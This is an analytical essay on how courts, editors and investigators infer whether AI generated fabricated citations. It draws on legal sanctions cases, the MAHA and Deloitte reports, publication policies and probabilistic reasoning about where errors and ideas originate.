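Gorenstein ruled out other people because Lindsay had written that no other "individual or computer system" played a substantive role, apart from standard research and word processing software. He accepted her statement about individuals but rejected the part about computer systems. This reasoning is fair in court, where a party is held to her own statements and a lawyer facing a fine has a strong reason to name any helper. It would be less convincing to a historian, because someone hiding AI use might also be hiding a helper.

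Lindsay's silence is better evidence, because a lawyer who had innocently copied the cases from an older brief could produce that brief. She had several chances and produced nothing. Two months after the judge's first order, she also filed an appeal brief with two more fabricated citations, and in October 2025 an opponent reported eight false ones in another filing. One older brief with false citations would hardly explain all of these, since the filings covered different subjects. A research habit would explain them, whether it was hers or a regular helper's.

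In the extracts, Gorenstein gives no separate reason for thinking that Lindsay didn't invent the cases herself. A good reason is that inventing cases rarely works, because opposing lawyers look them up. One of the fake authorities in *Al-Haroun* was a decision supposedly by Mrs Justice Dias, and it went before Dias herself. The High Court remarked that a deliberate attempt to deceive her with it was bound to fail. People do sometimes try, though, and the same judgment mentions a barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately arranging, without any AI, for a fake authority to reach a court.

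Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 briefs each cite several fake cases. In 85 briefs, the cases came from the signing lawyer's own use of AI. In 14, they came from a client, a helper or an older document that had got them from AI, and in one, someone invented them deliberately. A court that said "AI generated these citations" every time would be right 99 times, while one that said "this lawyer used AI" would be right 85 times. Gorenstein made the second finding, and he was probably right, judging mainly by how Lindsay behaved when he questioned her.

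### Two explanations for five missing cases

In *Ayinde*, the English courts handled the same uncertainty more cautiously. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that don't exist. The citation number for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates.

In the High Court case *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the claimant's barrister, Forey, cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, and said she had taken it from her own list of cases. Mr Justice Ritchie rejected that explanation. The council's barrister suggested that she had used AI, but Ritchie said he couldn't decide that because Forey had not given sworn evidence or faced cross-examination. He found instead that she had cited fake cases without caring whether they existed, and ordered her and the law center that had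 instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

Two months later, the case came before two judges. They thought that either Forey had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and her signed denial was untrue. They didn't have to decide which, because both would be contempt of court.

They did mention some evidence of AI use. Forey's draft had the American spelling "emphasized", while her correspondence had the British one, and the style was formulaic. The spelling is useful because it differs from that in her own letters. On its own it would mean little, since plenty of British writers use "-ize" and a spellchecker can introduce it. Transcription can also remove this kind of evidence. Readers of only the first judgment would miss the American spelling, because Ritchie gave that judgment orally and the transcript quotes the same sentence with "emphasised", presumably because whoever prepared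 it used British spelling.

Style can also suggest that a person rather than a model wrote a false citation. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a non-existent appeal decision. Mr Justice Kerr thought the summary read like the work of a lawyer whose first language wasn't English. The two said it had come from their "extensive legal network", which leaves open who or what wrote it.

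The search for a source in *Ayinde* was more informative than the spelling. Forey said that she had compiled her list from various websites, but nobody suggested that the fake cases had ever appeared on them. Her solicitors searched the internet and found the cases only in Ritchie's judgment and in reports about it. This makes copying from a public web page unlikely. An internet search reveals little about private documents, though, and Forey had deleted the list itself on a senior colleague's advice.

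The two scenarios leave out at least one other. Forey suggested that she might have run ordinary web searches and used the AI-generated summaries above the results without realizing what they were. In that case, her denial would be false but honest. The judges noted that there was no evidence for this and that her lawyers hadn't directly argued it. The possibility still matters because carelessness isn't enough for contempt, which requires that she knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true.

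The judges could limit themselves to two scenarios because they were deciding only whether there might have been a contempt. Proving contempt would have required the criminal standard of proof. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because a summary hearing couldn't easily settle the facts, and referred Forey to her regulator instead.

### When the chatbot's own words are still there

Some filings contain much better evidence of AI use than a false citation. Midpage's *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone* (2025) summarizes a shell company's suit over events at Paramount. Magistrate Judge Moses found a leftover line in one of the plaintiff's filings that began "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". In June 2026, Judge Ho found that nearly all of the plaintiff's later motions showed signs of AI use, including non-existent cases, chatbot formatting and parts of the drafter's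 prompts. National Law Review covers all three of the court's rulings on the AI use.

A person could type the leftover line as a joke, but nobody seriously thinks that happened. The false citations therefore add almost no further evidence that someone used AI. For example, if the probability is already 99% because of the leftover line, a false citation with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises it only to 99.98%.

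The chatbot's line offering a "revised" version doesn't show whether AI produced the fake cases, because somebody had given the chatbot a draft that may already have contained them. The false citations are therefore still evidence about whether AI supplied the authorities or only edited the prose. The line also doesn't identify who used the chatbot. The company's lawyer had let other people file papers through his account, and he admitted that he hadn't prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of the motions.

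The court didn't sanction the plaintiff's side for using AI. In the first ruling, it treated the leftover line as evidence that the lawyer had neglected his duties. In the last, which awarded the defendants $85,056, Ho objected to motions that broke an earlier order, repeated failed arguments and contained invented quotations.

### Why courts can usually leave the origin open

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court explained that this requires at least reading the cases one cites. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case can't have read it, so they have broken the rule whether the case came from a chatbot, a colleague, an old brief or their own imagination. The false citation therefore proves the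 breach without any argument about likelihood ratios.

The lawyers in *Mata* could have read their fake cases, because ChatGPT had produced texts for them, so reading a case has to mean reading it in a reliable source. A British tax tribunal made this point in *Harber* (2023). The taxpayer relied on nine fake decisions that she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office, and when asked whether AI had produced them, she said it was "possible". She asked how the tribunal knew that the tax authority's cases were any more genuine, and it answered that the authority had provided complete judgments, which were also on public websites.

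English lawyers have a similar duty to check citations, and courts there have also acted without deciding where false ones came from. In *Bandla* (2025), a former solicitor cited 25 non-existent cases and denied using AI. The judge threw out his appeal because he had cited the cases and never withdrawn or explained them.

Judges have good reason to rule that a cited case is fake without deciding where the citation came from. They can establish in an afternoon that the case doesn't exist, while evidence of the source may be in a private chat account that nobody will open. Many rulings about fake cases are therefore weaker evidence of model use than they look, because a judge who mentions AI in passing may never have had to consider other explanations.

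### What changes when bad faith is at issue

The origin of a false citation also matters when a court decides what the lawyer knew. In New York's federal courts, a judge who punishes a lawyer on the court's own initiative must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. One way to show this is conscious avoidance, which means the lawyer knew something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A lawyer who takes a false citation from a trusted colleague's brief is careless, but had less reason to suspect it than one who pastes in a chatbot's citations after years of publicity about *Mata*.

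In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the inference that Lindsay used AI helped support a finding of bad faith. Gorenstein quoted earlier rulings that presenting AI hallucinations as real cases is itself bad faith. He also relied on her evasive answers and repeated false filings, so his finding didn't rest on the inference alone.

*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a February 2026 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, is the fullest example. Steven Feldman represented a company in a trademark dispute, and 14 of the 60 cases cited in his first brief didn't exist. Judge Failla asked him to explain, and his answer contained a false quotation. While waiting for a hearing, he submitted another brief with another fake case. When she questioned him under oath, he admitted some use of AI but gave long and inconsistent accounts of what he had used it for, so she had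 to infer the rest.

Part of her evidence was Feldman's writing style. His written answer compared lawyers to the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and quoted *Fahrenheit 451*. Three days later he filed a letter whose first paragraph was one nine-line run-on sentence full of mistakes. The contrast is good evidence that something other than Feldman wrote or heavily edited the first document, but it doesn't by itself show that AI supplied the citations in a different document.

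The false quotation is more ambiguous than Failla thought. Feldman attributed a passage to *Mata* that isn't in it. Failla searched for the words and found them in a 2023 article on a law firm's website. Feldman said he had meant to cite the article but removed the citation. Failla, who by then had reason to distrust him, didn't believe this and concluded that AI had generated the citation from the start. The exact wording shows that the passage came from the article, but a person could have copied it as easily as a chatbot with web search could.

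The last fake case is better evidence. Feldman cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC", with a 2018 appeal decision that supposedly confirmed a 2012 one. He had meant to cite a different *Himmelstein*, a New York case that he had cited correctly before. He said that he had picked the wrong result from a Google Scholar search, and his screenshot did show a real case called "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC":

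| | Feldman's brief | Case in his screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the trial court's decision | 2012 | 2013 |
| Its citation | 44 F. Supp. 3d 1 | 931 F. Supp. 2d 48 |
| Citation of the appeal | 908 F.3d 49 | none shown |

Choosing the wrong search result would explain most of the name, but not the year, the numbers or the appeal. A model completing a citation from a partly correct name could produce all of them. Failla decided that the simplest explanation was right and that Feldman had used AI, and this evidence strongly supports that conclusion.

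Judge Failla found that Feldman had either known or been aware of a high probability that using AI in this way would produce false citations. This finding matters most for the first brief. By the time he filed the later ones, an opposing lawyer and the judge had both warned him, so filing any unchecked citation would have been reckless, whatever its source. Before those warnings, the main reason to think he knew of the danger was that he was using AI. Failla wrote that Feldman would have broken Rule 11 even if she had believed his whole story. Because she also found bad faith and a long pattern of misconduct, she entered judgment against his client without a trial. National Law Review (2026) reports that in October 2026 she also awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him.

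### What the case counts leave out

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company whose blog analyzes the data. Of these, 1,492 (68%) were in the United States.

This total doesn't show that fake citations nearly always come from AI. With a few exceptions that Charlotin makes at his discretion, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-hallucinated material. He says he doesn't track fake citations in general. A lawyer who invented a case without AI shouldn't be in the database, and a court that wrongly blamed a chatbot would add to the count.

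Somebody also has to notice the fake case, a judge has to write about it, and the decision has to reach Charlotin. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database relies on contributions from the public. Courts that publish their decisions online are bound to be overrepresented. The database's total can only grow, even when fake cases become less frequent. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the number of such cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake case they see.

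A Canadian count is more useful here because it starts from fake citations. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts and tribunals identified at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. In 102 of those decisions (74%), they found or presumed that AI was responsible. The other 36 may also involve AI, since the court may not have needed to decide the cause. Because the count includes presumed AI use, the 74% reflects what judges believed, and the true share could be higher or lower.

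Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, tested how often models invent cases by giving about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations in two case-law databases. The early GPT-4o models hallucinated a much smaller share of their citations than the GPT-3.5 models, but the improvement didn't last, and 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were hallucinated. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

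At about ten citations per document, the average across the test, a 6.57% error rate gives a 49% chance of at least one false citation if the errors are independent:

$$1-(1-0.0657)^{10} \approx 0.49$$

So about half of such documents would contain no false citation even if nobody checked them. A brief without false citations is therefore weak evidence that its author avoided AI. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the lawyer had used this model would still put the chance at about 34% after finding every citation genuine.

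How strongly a fake case in a brief suggests model use depends partly on how often lawyers invent cases without a model, and we don't know that rate. Liu and colleagues write that hallucinated citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI, which is surely right, but they give no figure. If we guess that unaided lawyers invented one case in every 10,000 citations, a fake one would be about 650 times as likely to come from GPT-5.1 as from an unaided lawyer.

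### What editors punish

Editors can't put an author under oath and often have thousands of submissions to review, so their rules depend more on what they can see in the text. Three of these rules differ considerably in how they treat a non-existent reference.

In August 2025, Wikipedia's volunteer editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an article without the usual week of discussion if a model wrote it and no person properly reviewed it. The evidence can include false references, remarks addressed to a chatbot's user, and citations that make no sense, such as a link to a paper on an unrelated subject. The signs must be strong enough that only a model could plausibly have written the page. Under the rule, one non-existent reference isn't conclusive, because people make typing errors and links stop working. If a person invented the sources on purpose, administrators can use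 an older rule against hoaxes.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, announced two separate offenses for its 2026 meeting. The first was failing to disclose significant use of language models, for which the organizers could reject a paper. The second was including hallucinated references, which violated the conference's code of ethics and was also grounds for rejection, even if the authors had disclosed model use. The second offense is close to the lawyer's duty to read cited cases, since authors are responsible for a reference however it got there. But calling a reference "hallucinated" assumes that a model produced it. An author might instead have copied a reference to a nonexistent paper from an older bibliography, though that would be an awkward defense, because copying without checking is also careless.

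In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced the heaviest penalty, a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Its examples of such evidence included hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will.

| Rule | What it punishes | Standard of proof | Appeal |
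|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's deletion rule | Model-written text that nobody reviewed | Only a model could plausibly have produced the page | To the administrator, then to other editors in a deletion review |
| ICLR 2026 | Undisclosed model use and, separately, hallucinated references | The organizers' judgment | Conferences seldom reopen such rejections, because of their tight schedules |
| arXiv | Failure to check a model's output | "Incontrovertible evidence", which a moderator documents and a section chair confirms | Authors can appeal |

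arXiv's two examples are not equally strong. A leftover comment from a chatbot is about as close to incontrovertible as evidence of this kind gets, as in the LiveVideo papers. A non-existent reference shows beyond doubt that the authors didn't check it, but not that a model produced it. The false "Heimdallr" reference in a 2022 conference paper, from before ChatGPT, would look just as hallucinated if it turned up in a new preprint. Its authors would need to show on appeal where they had found it, and people who paste references from other papers rarely keep a record.

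## Whether a model-made error shows that the idea came from the model

An author whose paper cites a non-existent article may admit that a chatbot supplied the reference but insist that everything else is their own work. This can be true, but how believable it is depends on how the paper's claim relates to the error. The error is ornamental if the author already held the claim and added the false reference afterwards. It is supporting if the claim rests on the invented source, and constitutive if the idea is the invented fact.

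Suppose a student writing about a canal company argues, from her lecture notes, that high tolls ruined the small carriers. She asks a chatbot for a source and cites the article it gives her, which doesn't exist. Her argument doesn't depend on that article, so the error reveals very little about where the argument came from. Suppose also that out of 1,000 students, 100 take both their argument and their footnotes from a chatbot, 200 take only their footnotes, and 700 don't use one. One in five students in each of the first two groups hands in a false reference, as does one of the other 700. A chatbot then produced the false reference in 60 of the 61 essays that contain one (98%), but it supplied the argument in only 20 of them (33%), about the same proportion as among all chatbot users (100 of 300).

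Now suppose the essay states that tolls took 37% of a carrier's income, and the invented article is its only source. This is a supporting error. The chatbot may have supplied the figure along with the article, or the student may have found the figure in the course reading, forgotten where, and asked the chatbot for a source. Suppose the first happens 70% of the time. The teacher searches the course reading and doesn't find the figure. If the student had found it there, the search would have had an 80% chance of turning it up. The odds that the figure came from the chatbot are therefore 70 to 6 (30 × 0.2), a probability of about 92%. This is evidence that the figure and any conclusion that depends on it came from the chatbot, but not that the general complaint about high tolls did.

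If the essay's thesis is that a boatmen's strike in 1811 forced the company to cut its tolls, and there was no strike, the error is part of the thesis itself. If a model made up the strike, the thesis must have come from the model, either directly or through somebody else's text. The student's explanation of why the company gave in could still be her own.

One error can play different roles in different claims. Bixonimania was essential to the sentence in *Cureus* that described it, but the paper's measurements of 250 patients didn't depend on it.

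### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* identified seven cited sources that did not appear to exist. One was an article on adolescent anxiety credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had researched the subject but hadn't written the article.

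Nobody in the administration admitted using AI. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not answer them. But some of the report's links contained a leftover ChatGPT citation tag, according to a Washington Post article that the Daily Herald reprinted as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said that nobody could know definitively whether AI was used, as Law360 reports. That seems too cautious about the links, since a person is very unlikely to type such a tag. But the tags show only that somebody copied links from ChatGPT, so his caution about the report's text is reasonable.

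The White House replaced all seven references within hours, five of them with completely different sources and two with real studies by the same authors, NOTUS found. The claims changed too, in ways that Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, tracked:

| Claim with a false source | After the update |
|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | The new source, a report from the health research organization KFF, gives 21% and 17% |
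| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | There is "evidence of overprescription", with no figure |
| Antidepressant advertising uses vague symptom lists and leads to inappropriate requests from parents | Advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs |

The asthma figure disappeared along with its source, which suggests a supporting error, but a model may not have invented it. Harold Farber, the supposed author, had done similar research, and he called the claim an overgeneralization of it. Somebody could have garbled a figure from his real study, so an investigator would have to compare the asthma figure with those in the study before attributing it to a model.

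A model could have written the sentence containing the anxiety figures as well as its footnote, even though the error looks incidental because only the footnote had to be replaced. The model's figures could be roughly right because it had learned from real surveys. If a claim holds up without its false source, that shows the claim is defensible, but not who thought of it.

Officials said that the report's "substance" was unchanged, while Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association said that the report "should be junked". Both were talking about its reliability. Neither position establishes where the ideas came from, since models and people can both produce true or false claims.

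Kennedy's record is better evidence of where the idea came from. NOTUS notes that he has criticized mental health medication for years, so a chatbot used to write the report can't have given him that view. The way sources were used on this subject fits that explanation. The report claimed that therapy works at least as well as medication, but the review it cited had not studied therapy. The updated report instead cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that his research covered adults and couldn't be used for adolescents. The claim stayed in the report although neither source supported it, so it probably didn't come from either of them.

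### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's Australian firm had a contract for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalizes jobseekers who don't meet their welfare obligations. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious of the firm's July 2025 report when he saw that it credited a book to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He told a reporter that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

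Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which commissioned the review, list two non-existent books attributed to Crawford, one of them cited on at least five pages. They also list an untraceable article attributed to Carolyn Adams and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title.

Deloitte admitted much more than the White House did. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, the firm described three uses of AI:

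1. A ChatGPT-based tool helped to analyze the system's code, with the employment department's consent.
2. At the end of the review, staff had AI tools shorten a prepared summary of *Amato*, a court case about a welfare debt.
3. Staff also gave the tools a source list and draft citations to complete and format.

If the third point fully explains the false references, Deloitte's analysts already had their arguments and sources, and the AI only garbled the footnotes. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, and Carney's real article is in the journal issue that the report cited.

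The corrections fit less well with the idea that a real source was behind each false footnote, because Deloitte could then have restored that source from the source list. Rudge instead found that Deloitte had replaced single false references with five or more real ones. He concluded, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". Crawford and another legal scholar, Janina Boughey, said that the replacements didn't clearly support the claims, according to BABL AI's *Deloitte Report for Canberra Questioned Over Suspected AI-Generated Quote*. A firm under scrutiny might add extra references to be safe, but weak replacements suggest that some claims never had a proper source. Those claims still may not have come from a chatbot, because consultants can write from experience and look for footnotes later.

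The report also contained a constitutive error. It quoted "Justice Davis" in *Amato* as saying, in paragraphs 25 and 26, that the decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. A journalist pointed out, in a query that appears in further emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, that the judge's name is Davies and that the orders contain neither the quotation nor any paragraphs with those numbers. A lawyer could hold this view of debts without a chatbot's help, but could not have learned from the orders that Davies had expressed it in those words. The error is therefore evidence that the claim about the judge came from a model, but not that the legal principle did. Even the quotation might already have been in the summary that staff gave the AI to shorten, and checking this would require that summary.

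Deloitte's corrected report disclosed the tool that had analyzed the code. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes Rudge calling this "a confession" that the firm had used AI for "a core analytical task". Deloitte blamed the false citations on the later publishing work, where AI was also used, and the analysis isn't known to have produced any. Someone who judged the model's influence by its errors would therefore have focused on the publishing work and missed the analysis, which was closer to the review's findings.

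Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The employment department warned that the errors could undermine the substance and credibility of the analysis, and demanded the return of the last payment, A$97,587. Deloitte repaid it, and its chief executive wrote in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

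Karp (2025) reports that the department's staff found 59 potential errors in a quick review. Their checklist includes wrong dates and two authors whose first names were swapped, so 59 is not a count of hallucinations. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

Deloitte's Canadian firm similarly defended a report for a provincial government. According to Entrepreneur's *This Government Paid Deloitte $1 Million for a Report*, the firm said that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". This explanation is plausible, since ornamental errors arise from looking for support after writing a claim, but the firm had an obvious interest in giving it.

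### A few false references among many good ones

Zhao and colleagues compared unmatched references before and after the arrival of chatbots. Two of their results suggest opposite conclusions about how much of a paper came from a model.

First, false references are usually a small part of a paper's reference list. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. This looks like authors asking a chatbot for an occasional source.

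But a model also supplies real references, and these don't stand out. Suppose a paper has 40 references and two are a model's inventions. The number of references that the model suggested is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{k}{h(1-c)}$$

where k is the number of false references left, h is the share of the model's references that are false, and c is the share of the false ones that the author removed. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which h ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. If the author removed none, the two false references imply about ten suggestions at the lower rate and about two at the higher. At the 11.4% that Naser measured for GPT-5-mini, they imply about 18, or 35 if the author had caught half of the false ones. As models improve, the same two errors become compatible with a model having supplied nearly the whole bibliography.

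The second result supports this less innocent reading. Zhao and colleagues found that when a paper contained hallucinated references, its valid references leaned toward more productive and more highly cited authors than the reference lists of similar papers did. Hallucinated references have the same bias. The real people they credit have 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable genuine references. If models favor such authors, a model probably chose some of the valid references too.

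Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which is fair. They matched the papers by date, field and length of reference list, but apparently not by the authors' experience. Authors who cite hallucinated work tend to have published less, and newcomers may cite famous people because they haven't heard of others. Comparing the same authors' papers from before and after chatbots became available would help separate the two explanations.

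In the US health report, one of the leftover ChatGPT tags was attached to a New York Times product-review article about baby formula, so ChatGPT had apparently supplied a real source as well as false ones. Even if a model had chosen every reference, it would have influenced what the author read but might not have supplied the argument.

### What survives a retelling

Most people who take an idea from a chatbot put it into their own words. Suppose a chatbot writes, "In June 1811, boatmen led by Josiah Pell struck at Marsh Lock, and the company cut its tolls by 37%." The whole story is false, and the article the chatbot cites doesn't exist.

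| Part of the answer | After a retelling | Would someone else make it up? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's wording | Usually gone | – |
| The article's volume and pages | Usually gone | – |
| Josiah Pell | The same, or left out | Almost certainly not |
| 37% | 37%, or "over a third" | Unlikely for 37%, quite possible for "over a third" |
| The strike at Marsh Lock | A strike | Possible without the place |
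| The strike caused the cut | The same | Easily |

The student is likely to keep a causal claim because she needs it for her argument, but it is weak evidence of copying, since anybody might guess that a strike had lowered tolls. A name is far more distinctive and can't be paraphrased, although the student can leave it out. A number loses its value as evidence once somebody rounds it.

The sentence about bixonimania in *Cureus* could be traced to the experiment because it kept the name of the disease. If it had said only that blue light may darken the skin around the eyes, no reader could have made the connection. The corrected US health report, by contrast, kept the general claim about asthma prescriptions but dropped the 25–40% figure, which was the only distinctive part.

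### Ideas that outlast their errors

An author who checks a chatbot's answer can remove the errors and keep the idea, so the absence of a shared error is very weak evidence that the author came up with the idea independently. In the example of 1,000 students, 80 of the 100 who took their argument from a chatbot had no false references. Those 80 are among the 939 students with no false references, so a clean bibliography only lowers the probability that a chatbot supplied the argument from 10% to 8.5%.

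Some errors also disappear before a paper is published. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained and 14.7% were gone. The second figure understates how often authors remove such errors, because the sample leaves out authors who checked their references before posting the preprint.

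Checking also affects the three positions differently. An author who finds an ornamental error has to remove a footnote, and one who finds a supporting error may have to remove a figure. A student who discovers that the strike never happened has to give up her thesis. The model's ideas that remain after careful checking are therefore mostly ones that are sound or that nobody can check, and they contain no invented fact that could reveal their source. This makes a careless student who took one footnote from a chatbot easier to catch than a careful student who took the whole argument.

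### What drafts, notes and chat logs add

Records of how someone wrote a text can show the order of events, which the finished text usually can't. If the canal student wrote in her March notes that tolls ruined the small carriers, and in April asked a chatbot for "a source for the claim that tolls ruined small carriers", she added the false article to support an idea she already had. If she asked what she should argue, and the chatbot's answer contains her thesis, the thesis probably came from the chatbot, even if every reference in the essay is real.

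A draft with an empty footnote also suggests that the point came before the citation. If the paragraph and its false footnote were pasted in together, they probably have the same source, though the student could have written the paragraph in another file.

Deloitte's letter shows how much such information can add, since readers could not have learned from the finished report that one AI tool analyzed code and others completed citations. But the letter is the firm's own account, and the employment department disputed the letter's statement that Deloitte had told the department what caused the errors. The original source list, the draft citations and the AI's output would be better evidence. If the non-existent books are missing from the source list and the drafts but present in the output, the AI added them. If the sentences they support are in drafts from before the AI completed the citations,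 the publishing work didn't produce those sentences.

The student could still have got the idea from earlier AI use. A dated note doesn't rule this out, because it shows that she had the idea by March but not how she got it, and she may have asked a different chatbot in February. The wording of her April request doesn't rule it out either, since people can ask one chatbot to find sources for what another has told them.
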